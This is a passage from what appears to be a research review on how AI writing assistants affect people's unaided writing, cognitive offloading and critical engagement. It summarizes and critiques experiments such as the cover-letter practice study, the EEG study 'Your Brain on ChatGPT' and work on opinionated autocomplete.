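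| Final problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by asking for the answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, which left more weak solvers among the AI users. The second experiment screened everyone with a pretest before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

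In all three experiments, the gap in skipping is about half the gap in solving. Up to half of the loss could therefore come from people giving up, and that part would reflect less effort rather than less skill.

Practicing with AI had the opposite effect on people who were learning to write cover letters. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, gave 2,238 adults a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the page easy to navigate. One group then practiced on a poorly written letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it according to those principles. Another group practiced without the tool, and a third did not practice. Everyone then revised a new letter without AI.

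People who had practiced with AI wrote better letters than those who had practiced alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, even though they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations on another test the next day, which 87% of participants took. GPT-4o scored the letters, and its scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores. The advantage was smaller when separate readers compared pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview. They picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from those who had practiced alone 50% of the time.

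In a further experiment with 2,003 people, Lira and colleagues had one group read a letter that the AI had revised, with no chance to edit it. This group did as well on the unaided test as people who had practiced with the tool, so the benefit seems to come from seeing a good example.

Contractor and Reyes also found gains that remained after students lost access to AI, in the experiment with 211 undergraduates described earlier. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it, and the AI group could use GPT-4o. About a week later, 204 of them returned for a ten-question test and a 20-minute essay, both without AI. They had not known there would be another test.

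Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the test immediately after the first session and 5.1 points higher on the test a week later. By this measure, about three-quarters of the gain lasted. In standard deviations, both effects are 0.27, because scores on the longer second test were less spread out. Cheating may have inflated the immediate gain. Students with AI access broke the rules more often on the immediate test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the gain.

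On the later essay, the AI group scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for style and clarity and 0.26 higher for relevance to the question. Its overall marks were 0.20 higher, a difference that could be chance (p = .143). The study could have detected students learning less because they had AI, but it could not detect whether their writing got worse, since they took no writing test at the start.

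### Why the results differ

How well people write without the assistant depends a lot on what they had used it for. Contractor and Reyes classified the students who had used AI by their chat logs and found that 49% had mainly worked with it, for instance by asking it to explain concepts, while 32% had mainly had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote assisted essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were only 0.02 better. For students who had worked with it, the difference was 0.05 on the assisted essay and 0.22 on the unaided one, though the 0.22 estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero.

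This comparison is limited because the students chose how to use AI, and the fractions experiment shows how such choices can mislead. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the final problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people who had the AI and said they had not used it solved 89%. Leaving the AI unused would not itself improve their fractions, so these people were probably abler or more determined, even though the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly. *Borrowed or kept?* is stronger evidence on this point because it randomly assigned how people used AI.

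Handing over work also reduces practice. In Chen's study, free-use students wrote an estimated 56% of their submitted text themselves, compared with 78% in the restricted classes, and spent about nine fewer minutes actively drafting each assignment. By Chen's coding, the groups differed most in how much they delegated ideas and reasoning. Contractor and Reyes's students, by contrast, spent as long on the task with AI as without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes point out that students have little else to do in a laboratory session, whereas at home they often use AI to finish sooner, in which case the same tool could leave them knowing less.

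People in both the cover-letter experiment and *Borrowed or kept?* received finished text from an AI, but the tests required different skills, so the results conflict less than they seem to. A reader can see from one good letter what a short paragraph or a useful heading looks like, and can apply it to the next letter. An essay about banning cars offers much less to copy when the next question is about the four-day week, because the writer has to find new reasons and answer new objections. Lira and colleagues' participants had also just had a lesson on the principles the letter illustrated. Their result is good evidence that AI examples can teach conventions of form, but weak evidence about learning to construct an argument.

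The comparison group also matters. People who practiced writing a cover letter alone scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher the next day than people who had not practiced, so an AI tool could beat solo practice without being a very good teacher. Lira and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 2,997 people, in which some received a rewritten letter and comments from a professional editor. People who practiced with AI still scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the unaided test than the editor group, but readers choosing whom to interview had no preference between the two groups.

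Contractor and Reyes also pooled 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments on AI and learning, in subjects including mathematics. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tended to come from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from settings where it acted as a coach. Because the settings differed so much, the average is not much help in deciding how to use a chatbot for essays.

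The experiments also differ in how long people used AI and how soon they worked without it.

| Study | Time with AI | Last unaided test | No-AI group | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Three assignments over six weeks | The following week | Yes | Decay or failure to acquire |
| Aldamen and colleagues | Three rounds of writing | Four weeks later | Yes | Decay or failure to acquire |
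| Yuan | Four essays in four weeks | About four weeks later | No | Decay only |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | A week later | Yes | Less learning from one session |
| Lira and colleagues | About 4 minutes | A day later | Yes | Less learning from one practice task |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | About 13 minutes | 15 to 20 minutes later | Yes | An immediate drop in writing |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Immediately | Yes | An immediate drop in mathematics or reading |

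The clearest losses appeared in the two sets of experiments that tested people within half an hour. In the studies that had a no-AI group and waited at least a day before testing, only Chen's free-use classes did worse than that group, and only slightly. Part of the immediate loss may be temporary, as people readjust to working alone, but neither team that found an immediate loss tested its participants again, so this remains a guess. The tasks also varied too much for the table to show how harm changes over time.

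Some learners may benefit less than others. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the immediate gain in test scores was close to zero for students in the bottom quarter by grades or admissions test scores, and larger for most other students. Lira and colleagues found no such difference by initial writing skill, perhaps because reading an example letter demands little of the learner, while getting a useful explanation from a chatbot requires knowing what to ask.

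### Ways of using AI that preserve skill

The arrangements with the best unaided results mostly made people think before taking anything from the AI. Participants in Liu, Guo and colleagues' study had to commit to a position, the Jordanian students had to state a claim and defend it, and Chen's restricted classes had to justify what they did with each suggestion. In the Jordanian study, ordinary users carried ChatGPT's wording or claims into their drafts almost unchanged in 52.5% of traceable cases, compared with 2.5% for students with the questioning tutor.

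It is harder to say which part of these arrangements helps. Chen's restricted classes had both limits on what students could ask the assistant and compulsory reflection, and the study can't separate their effects. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who drafted a position first also compared arguments, rewrote more and spent about a minute longer on the task. Adjusting for the extra time didn't change the result, but the study can't separate the effect of drafting first from the effects of comparing arguments and rewriting more.

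In *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, Dai (2026) tested two kinds of training, separately and together. For six weeks, 120 English majors in China wrote argumentative essays, and they used feedback from Claude Sonnet 4 on two of the essays. One group learned to go through the feedback item by item, deciding whether each comment was valid, making a specific change and checking the result. Another practiced predicting their own scores and comparing them with the teacher's. A third group did both, and a fourth used the feedback without any training.

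Dai measured how much each essay improved between first and final draft, on a 100-point scale. Across the two AI-assisted essays and a last one without AI, the average improvement was 3.1 points with no training, 4.6 with score prediction, 6.1 with the feedback procedure and 7.9 with both. The groups ranked in the same order on the unassisted essay, so learning to judge feedback seems to help people revise alone too. But every group used AI, so the study can't show that the trained students revised better than they would have after ordinary teaching. Improvement between drafts is also an imperfect measure of writing skill, because a student who writes a strong first draft has less to fix.

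Protecting unaided skill may lower performance while the tool is available. Chen's restricted classes averaged 3.83 on their assignments, against 4.02 for the free-use classes, and a student might well prefer the higher mark. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who had to take a position first also wrote better-reasoned essays with the AI, scoring 0.78 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who copied from it.

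The most defensible advice from these experiments for people who want to keep writing well on their own is to work out a position before opening the chatbot, and to use it for questions, explanations and criticism. An example of good form can also be worth studying. The evidence against having the chatbot write the argument is reasonably good for effects over the next half hour, but much weaker for effects over the next year.

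### Experienced writers over months and years

None of these experiments shows decay in experienced writers over months or years, and none was designed to look for it. The longest periods of AI use lasted weeks, and the participants in those studies were students, most of them writing in a foreign language. Lira and colleagues recruited adults with an average age between 36 and 42, but had them practice only one kind of letter for a few minutes. The evidence on deskilling at work comes from doctors and programmers.

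The student results may not apply to professionals. Students on a writing course are usually improving, so their scores may not fall even if they lose some skill. A journalist with twenty years' practice has probably stopped improving at that rate, so any loss would be easier to see. But a skill built over twenty years may also survive long disuse.

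## Cognitive offloading and how it is measured

In the studies of unaided writing, an assistant's effect depended largely on which parts of the work people had given it. Researchers who want to predict which habits will weaken a writer's skills therefore need to measure this offloading. They have tried reading chat logs, questioning writers, testing what writers remember of their own essays, and recording brain activity with EEG.

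### A synonym and a counterargument

Cognitive offloading, which is much older than AI, means using actions or aids outside the head to make a task less mentally demanding. This is how *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) summarizes the standard definition, which comes from a 2016 review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. The definition doesn't imply harm, and it covers using a shopping list or a calculator as well as asking a chatbot for an outline.

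Suppose a student is writing an essay arguing that the town library should open on Sundays. The student asks a chatbot for another word for "important", and it offers "essential" and "valuable". The student still has to know what point they want to make in order to choose between them, and can spend the minute saved on the argument.

Then the student asks for the best case against Sunday opening. The chatbot replies that staff would cost too much for the number of visitors, but that volunteers could cover the shift. The student pastes in both points. To find that objection without the chatbot, the student would have had to read the essay as an opponent would and look for its weakest claim, which they will have to do without help in an exam. Doing this might also have changed the essay, because someone who starts to worry about staff costs may decide to argue for opening only one branch.

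The same two requests could affect other people differently. Someone learning English may need to practice finding the right word. A columnist who has already listed five objections and asks only what is missing has done the hard part and is using the chatbot as a check. Offloading helps if writers put the saved effort into harder thinking, but it weakens their skill if they hand over something they still need to practice.

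Teachers can give lower-order writing tasks to AI so that students can concentrate on analysis and revision. Alam cites a study by Hong and colleagues (2025) of a course that did this, which led to larger gains in critical thinking.

Alam also draws on Shaw and Nave's 2026 distinction between offloading and "cognitive surrender". A person who offloads delegates a particular task and keeps reasoning, while a person who surrenders adopts the AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, because a pasted paragraph looks the same in either case. Every way of measuring offloading has some version of this problem.

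| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and revision logs | What the writer asked for and how much of the answer reached the text | Thinking between prompts, and help from tools outside the log |
| Questionnaires | Habits across many tasks | Whatever people don't notice or don't like to admit |
| Recall of one's own text | Whether the writer took in the wording | Whether the writer understands the argument or could make another |
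| EEG | Patterns of brain activity during writing | What the writer was thinking about, and whether they learned anything |

### Scoring the logs

Chen turned the four layers of offloading (surface, structure, ideas and reasoning) into scores. For each of the 336 assignments that students wrote with AI, coders examined the prompts, the AI's replies, the student's decisions about what to adopt, and the changes between draft and final version. They then scored each layer from 1 (the student did that part of the work) to 5 (the AI did most of it and the student changed little). The library essay might get a 2 for surface, since the student asked for one word, and a 4 or 5 for reasoning.

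Two coders independently scored a quarter of the assignments. Chen measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and treats a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5. On this scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the coders reached 0.82 for surface, 0.83 for structure, 0.79 for ideas and 0.86 for reasoning. These values are high, so two people reading the same log will usually score it alike, though both could be wrong about what the student was thinking.

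Among the 112 students who had access to AI, those who offloaded more later scored lower for higher-order thinking on the final essay, which they wrote without AI. The last column of this table shows the difference in that score, on a five-point scale, for each extra point of offloading. The figures are adjusted for students' kind of class, first essay, confidence and experience with AI.

| Layer | Average offloading, restricted AI | Average offloading, free AI use | Later unaided score, per extra point |
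|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 3.68 | 4.10 | −0.24 |
| Structure | 3.05 | 3.92 | −0.30 |
| Ideas | 2.91 | 3.88 | −0.21 |
| Reasoning | 2.73 | 3.79 | −0.34 |

The differences between layers could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.06 or 0.07. Reasoning has the largest coefficient, as one would expect if having an assistant supply counterarguments matters more than having it supply synonyms. But ideas have the smallest coefficient, below even grammar and vocabulary.

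Chen puts more weight on another calculation, which multiplies each layer's coefficient by how much more the free-use classes offloaded at that layer. This gives −0.34 for reasoning and −0.08 for surface. The surface figure is small mainly because the restricted classes could also ask for help with language, so the two groups differed little in surface offloading. Chen's discussion says ideas and reasoning have the largest estimates, but in this calculation the estimate for structure (−0.24) is larger in size than the one for ideas (−0.20).

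Students who handed over a lot at one layer also tended to do so at the others, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Because Chen analyzed the layers one at a time, the surface coefficient may partly reflect the same students' offloading of reasoning. Chen's study is reasonable evidence that students who handed over more of the work reasoned less well alone later, but it doesn't show which layer was responsible. It also doesn't rule out that students handed over more because they were struggling during the course.

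Part of the association may come from lost practice. When Chen added the share of text that students had written themselves, both measures predicted the final score. A student who had written 10 percentage points more of the text scored about 0.07 points higher, and each extra point of average offloading still went with a score 0.37 points lower. The loss associated with offloading was smaller among students who reported more planning and checking of their own writing. It was 0.33 points per point of offloading for those one standard deviation above average on this measure, compared with 0.54 for those one standard deviation below.

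Prompt counts alone would have missed much of the difference between free-use and restricted students. Free-use students sent about 14 prompts per assignment and restricted students about 8. Requests for counterarguments made up 11.9% of free-use prompts and 6.4% of restricted ones, while language polishing was more common in the restricted classes. Free-use students also used AI material almost unchanged in 24.2% of coded cases, compared with 7.2% in the restricted classes.

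Some students in the restricted classes apparently broke the rules, since 3% of the logged prompts from those classes were requests for a full rewrite, which was prohibited. The logs could not have recorded a student using a second chatbot on a phone.

### Counting the steps saved

A more automatic approach compares what people did with what they would have had to do alone. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, used software that records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and groups them into steps. For every step in which AI helped, they estimated the steps that an average person would have needed without it. The score is the share of steps saved:

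> offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) ÷ steps without AI

If the library essay took six steps with a chatbot and would have taken ten without one, its score is 0.4. The estimate of ten is the weak point because nobody observed those steps. Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of these imagined steps at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers, half with one hour for a task and half with four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score averaged 0.45 in that group and 0.31 in the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference (p = .018). Self-reported mental workload was almost identical, at 3.63 and 3.56.

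The proportion of AI-written code that programmers kept rose from 5% in the four-hour group to 15% in the one-hour group, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = .072). This result, from only 40 people, gives little reason to prefer the new score to a simple count of what the AI contributed.

The score also treats all steps alike. Having AI find a synonym or an objection might save the student one step in either case, so a study of writing would also need something like Chen's layers. Programmers with higher scores generally knew less about how their own code worked, but one group with moderate to high scores, who had used AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task, understood their code well.

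Researchers can also measure how similar a text is to the AI's output, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) does. Such measures can detect pasted sentences but are likely to miss an entire argument that a student takes from a chatbot and rewords.

### Asking people how they use AI

Questionnaires are cheaper and can cover months of use. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces two four-item scales designed to distinguish people who let AI think for them from people who use it to help them think. One item for dependent offloading reads "I prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly". One for autonomous offloading reads "I use AI suggestions as a starting point for my own thinking". People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answers within each scale are acceptably consistent, with a reliability of about 0.77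 out of a maximum of 1.

The two scales had a correlation of only 0.08 among 589 students and early-career workers in China, so a high score on one does not imply a low score on the other. The same person may let a chatbot write routine emails and argue with it about an essay. A single question about how much someone relies on AI would mix the two habits.

Zhu and colleagues surveyed the same people three times, two weeks apart. People who scored higher on dependent offloading in the first survey gave lower ratings in the third of their own independent judgment (a correlation of −0.30) and their ability to do similar tasks without AI (−0.23). Autonomous offloading correlated positively with both ratings (0.14 and 0.20). Both kinds of offloading had the same correlation (0.22) with feeling that AI saved time and effort, so if dependent use does cause harm, users may not be able to tell from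 how helpful the tool feels.

But the third survey also asked people to rate themselves. People who like to think of themselves as independent will probably agree that they use AI as a starting point and, a month later, that they could manage without it. The first survey did not ask about judgment or ability, so the study can't show that either changed. It supports using two scales but doesn't establish whether dependent offloading reduces skill.

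Better questions can help a little. *PAUSE*, Alam's self-assessment website, asks people how often they did particular things in the last two weeks, because asking what kind of person they are invites flattering answers. It also asks them to find a flaw in the reasoning of a short passage. Alam offers it as an aid to reflection and presents no evidence that its scores are reliable or valid. In Chen's study, students' own reports of offloading correlated fairly well with the coders' scores (0.66 to 0.77). Those students had to keep records of their AI use for the course, which probably helped them remember it.

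### Your Brain on ChatGPT

In the best-known study of offloading in writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, another could use a search engine, and the third had no tools. Everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions and had 20 minutes in each to write an essay. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with EEG while they wrote and interviewed them about the essay afterward.

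Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools. They switched conditions, so the former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and the others used ChatGPT for the first time in the study. All returned to topics they had already written about. The four sessions took place over four months.

The clearest difference was in recall. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence they had just submitted, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Even with groups this small, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT users also reported the weakest sense that the essay was their own, while people who used no tools reported the strongest.

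The recall result is plausible, because people who paste in a sentence have little reason to memorize it, but it does not necessarily show that they understood less. The student with the library essay might be unable to quote the paragraph about volunteers but still able to explain why staff costs matter. Participants also answered questions about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commentary on Kosmyna* that the original study does not report the results. They add that AI-written sentences may be more complex and so harder to quote.

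Kosmyna and colleagues reported that brain recordings showed the strongest and most widespread connectivity in people who wrote without tools, intermediate connectivity in search-engine users and the weakest in ChatGPT users. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users who now wrote without tools had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency ranges. People who had switched from no tools to ChatGPT had brain activity similar to that of the search-engine users. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted these results as signs of an accumulating "cognitive debt".

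### What the connectivity measure computes

EEG electrodes pick up tiny voltage changes that occur when many brain cells are active together. Software separates the signal into slower and faster rhythms, such as theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30).

"Connectivity" here is a statistical relationship between the signals at two electrodes. Kosmyna and colleagues used a measure known as the dynamic direct transfer function, which starts from an attempt to predict each signal from what came just before:

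> signal at B now = effect of B's own recent signal + effect of A's recent signal + effects of the other electrodes + remainder

If the recent signal at electrode A improves the prediction of the signal at electrode B, that counts as a connection from A to B. The measure calculates a separate strength for each direction and frequency range. A cap with 32 electrodes has 992 possible connections in each range, since each electrode can connect to 31 others.

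These brain measurements don't measure how hard someone is thinking. Composing a paragraph is a different task from reading and pasting one, so some difference in brain activity is expected. Stanković and colleagues note that lower connectivity could also reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. Concluding that people learned less requires separate evidence.

### Problems with the analysis

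Stanković and colleagues, psychologists in Vienna and Dresden, praise the study's ambition and data but think several results call for more cautious interpretation. Their first objection is that the study was too small. They calculate that a study with three groups and four sessions would need about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Researchers often accept a less demanding 80% chance, which by the same formula would take about 100 people, still nearly twice as many as took part. Some analyses of particular essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

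The number of comparisons makes this worse. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, without clearly explaining how they chose them, and then compared particular groups and sessions. Even if there were no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual cut-off of .05 would produce about 50 "significant" results. Researchers normally correct for this, and Kosmyna and colleagues say they did so "when multiple comparisons were involved". But they don't give the threshold they used, and they compare the reported p-values with .05, so readers can't tell how many of the connections would still be significant after a proper correction.

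Even the connections that did survive would be easy to misread, because a "significant connection" in the paper is one that was significantly stronger in one group than in another. Suppose 1,000 connections are about equally strong in two groups, except that 30 are slightly stronger in people without tools and 10 are slightly stronger in ChatGPT users. Counting significant connections gives 30 against 10, which looks like three times as much brain activity, even though the total could be almost the same. Stanković and colleagues recommend reporting effect sizes, which would show how much stronger each connection was.

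The counts also show a less consistent decline in connectivity with outside help than the summary suggests. Stanković and colleagues count more significant connections in the beta range for ChatGPT users than for people without tools, and in some ranges ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than search-engine users. Recall doesn't decline steadily with outside help either, since search-engine users quoted their essays as well as people without tools did. This suggests that recall suffers when a tool writes the sentences, but not when people only look things up.

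Some of the reporting is inconsistent. One figure includes a group that moved from no tools to a search engine, although nobody in the study did this. The paper mentions 55 people who completed the experiment but analyzes 54 without explaining the exclusion. More seriously, the results section reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, while the discussion and abstract report the opposite. Unless the underlying data show which version is right, recall in the fourth session can't support any conclusion.

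Participants also complained that the 20-minute limit was too short, and Stanković and colleagues suspect that this pushed them to rely on their tools more than they otherwise would have. Padmakumar and colleagues' programmers did rely more on their tools under time pressure. The ChatGPT group's results may therefore apply better to people in a hurry than to someone working on an essay over a weekend.

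These criticisms don't show that the opposite is true. The gap in recall after the first essay is still convincing, and lower engagement while a chatbot does the writing is plausible. The evidence is weakest in the fourth session, which is the basis for the claim that harmful effects persist when people later write unaided.

### Cognitive debt or lack of practice

The metaphor of cognitive debt comes from software. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Ward Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 to describe how releasing immature code saves time but creates more work later. Kosmyna and colleagues applied the idea to individual writers' minds. Choudhuri and colleagues, who surveyed 299 science and engineering students, proposed a cycle in which delegating work weakens people's ability to do it alone, which leads them to delegate more. Storey uses "cognitive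 debt" for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of the software it maintains.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the most exact definition of cognitive debt, which it treats as the stock of work that a person has produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. A student who submits an argument they can't follow takes on debt, but an experienced columnist who has a chatbot write a routine piece does not, provided they could have written it and can spot its mistakes. In this model, people reduce the debt by practicing unaided and working through the reasoning themselves. Testing writers for this debt would mean asking them to rebuild or correct an essay they had written with AI, a much broader task than quoting a sentence from it.

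Lack of practice is a simpler explanation than debt for the fourth-session result. The former ChatGPT users were writing without tools for the first time in the study, whereas the comparison group had already done so three times and had got used to composing an essay in 20 minutes with electrodes on their heads. Lack of practice alone should have left the former ChatGPT users' connectivity about the same as the no-tools group's in its first session, while a debt should have made it lower.

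Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity tended to be above the no-tools group's level in its first session and below its level in the third. This fits a lack of practice better than a cognitive debt. Unlike complete beginners, the former ChatGPT users already knew the topic and the laboratory, but they had missed three rounds of unaided writing. Familiarity with the topic could still be hiding a small debt, and data from nine people can't separate these possibilities.

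The familiar topics also complicate the results for people who switched to ChatGPT. They had already worked out their own argument on the topic and may have put some effort into comparing it with the chatbot's version. Alam cites this group as direct support for the idea that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. That may be true, and *Borrowed or kept?* supports it with a much larger randomized comparison. The fourth session adds little support because it combined a new tool with an old topic and had no group that repeated a topic with the same tool. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding such a group.

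Missing three 20-minute essays is unlikely to have much effect on adults who have been writing since school, so the results of the fourth session probably reflect participants getting used to the experiment more than losing the ability to write. Years without unaided practice could still prevent people from acquiring the skill.

A replication could test this by adding a group that spends the first three sessions on something other than writing, such as reading essays on the same topics. Everyone would then write alone, and raters would score the essays without knowing who had used ChatGPT. If the ChatGPT users did worse than the readers, lack of practice could not explain the difference, since neither group would have practiced. If the two groups scored equally, and both scored lower than people who had written alone throughout, lack of practice would be the likely cause.

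## Critical engagement with what the assistant proposes

Critical engagement, which means checking, questioning, changing or rejecting what the assistant proposes, separates offloading from cognitive surrender. In surveys, people report less of it when they trust the tool, and in experiments they miss many of the planted errors. But neither kind of study measures how well people judge the suggestions they get while writing.

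### Effort, ability and checking

Suppose a chatbot adds the same false sentence to two students' essays about libraries, claiming that Sunday opening doubled visitor numbers in a neighboring town. One student spends half an hour polishing the sentence and building a paragraph around it without asking whether it is true. The other grew up in that town, knows that its library closes on Sundays, and deletes the sentence in two seconds. Only the second student engaged critically with the claim, even though the first worked harder.

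Critical engagement also differs from general critical-thinking ability. Someone who scores well on a reasoning test may still let a false claim through when tired, and a mediocre scorer may look up every figure after being caught out once. Reasoning alone also can't verify some facts, such as how many people visit a library. To measure critical engagement, researchers need to know what the assistant proposed, whether it was any good, and what the writer did with it, and the two best-known surveys didn't ask about these.

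### What people say about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants each described three occasions when they had used it and answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically on each one. They reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%). Many meant that they had checked the output against their instructions or outside sources.

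Participants also rated their confidence on five-point scales. The odds that they reported critical thinking fell by about half with each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task (regression coefficient −0.69), which would lower a 59% chance to about 42%. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do it (0.26), and confidence in their ability to evaluate the output had a similar association (0.31).

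Lee and colleagues also asked participants whether AI had changed the effort required for six kinds of thinking. In 72% of the examples where recalling information was relevant, participants said it took less effort with AI, and in only 4% they said it took more. For evaluating quality, the figures were 55% and 16%. Lee and colleagues conclude that work is shifting from gathering information and carrying out tasks toward verifying and overseeing what the AI produces.

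These answers don't show that workers have become worse at thinking. People who report less effort may be doing the same thinking with better support, or they may be doing less of it. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused an easier task with less critical thinking. Before answering, all participants had read examples of critical thinking as simple as checking the tone of a generated email, which may have made them more likely to say they had thought critically.

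Skipping a check can also be sensible. A worker who trusts ChatGPT to fix grammar and doesn't reread the result may be right that the tool is reliable for that task and that a mistake would matter little. Among the 319 participants, 55 mentioned tasks too trivial to need critical thinking, 44 said they lacked time, and 58 described difficulty inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject. One sales representative had a daily quota and little time to think about the results, so more confidence in their own judgment would not have helped much.

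Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and reported that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores. However, all eight critical-thinking questions in the published version of the questionnaire ask people to rate themselves rather than testing their skill. One reads "How often do you critically evaluate the sources of information you encounter?" and another asks how confident people are at telling fake news from real news. Gerlich describes the questionnaire as drawing partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, in which people have to analyze arguments and evidence. The questions on AI use cover virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, and those on offloading ask about search engines and smartphones, so the study isn't specifically about LLMs or writing.

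The size of the association is also uncertain. One table gives a correlation of −0.49 between AI use and critical thinking, and the next gives −0.68 for the same two measures, without explanation. Gerlich's *Correction* (September 2025) replaces a table that had duplicated another one, but it does not address this discrepancy. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected.

The corrected table covers how often people do things like reading books or debating. Its main figures for education and gender are still identical to those in the table for critical-thinking scores. Two different outcomes are unlikely to produce the same numbers, so at least one of the tables probably still contains an error. The table for critical thinking also has no row for AI use, even though the text cites it as evidence that heavier users think less critically.

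Even if the figures were accurate, they wouldn't show whether AI use weakens critical thinking, because weaker critical thinkers may choose to use AI more. The surveys of medical students have the same problem. Age may also contribute to the association, since younger participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, and the published regression includes education but not age. Gerlich attributes more than half of the association (−0.25 out of −0.42) to offloading, but does so by assuming that AI use comes first, then offloading, then weaker critical thinking.

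### From forming ideas to responding to them

Recordings of people at work avoid some of these problems. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*, people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to favor one side. According to *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), the suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterward, often without their noticing. Later work found that opinionated assistants could change people's minds on a range of other social issues.

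To find out how this happens, Bhat and colleagues reanalyzed logs from 1,291 of the 2023 writing sessions. They also had 19 new participants do a similar task, then interviewed them while replaying what they had typed.

Bhat and colleagues describe a pattern they call reactive writing. Suggestions appeared after about two seconds without typing, which is often when a writer is working out what to say next. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. Writers then tended to ask whether they agreed with the suggestion, and if they broadly did, they kept it and added an example or a phrase of their own. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two participants read every suggestion in full at first but later accepted some before they had finished reading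 them.

In the logs, people with the assistant took an average of 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Bhat and colleagues estimate that these writers spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions. So they were paying attention, but much of it went to the assistant's ideas.

Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as online bullying, had about four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words they typed themselves. Part of this association may reflect the writing's influence on the suggestions, because the tool based them on the text so far, and someone who had already started writing about bullying would presumably see more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is more convincing because the researchers determined which assistant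 people got. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

A writer can check every suggestion, keep only the true ones and still produce a one-sided essay, because checking doesn't reveal points the assistant left out. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish trusting an AI's answers from giving up control over the direction of one's thinking. Someone may distrust a chatbot's facts and still let its replies determine which issues an essay covers. Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study generally felt in control because they could always edit or delete a suggestion, so a questionnaire about control would probably have missed the suggestions' effect on what they wrote.

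The assistant in these sessions was deliberately biased, used a GPT-3-generation model, and interrupted people during a task that took about four minutes. Bhat and colleagues therefore limit their strongest conclusions to tools that offer opinionated suggestions. A chatbot that someone opens after planning an essay would interrupt less, though it might still supply ideas they hadn't considered.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

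A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness unless the researcher knows how many of the suggestions were right. Suppose an assistant offers Ana and Ben the same 100 factual suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 76 | 64 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 4 | 16 |
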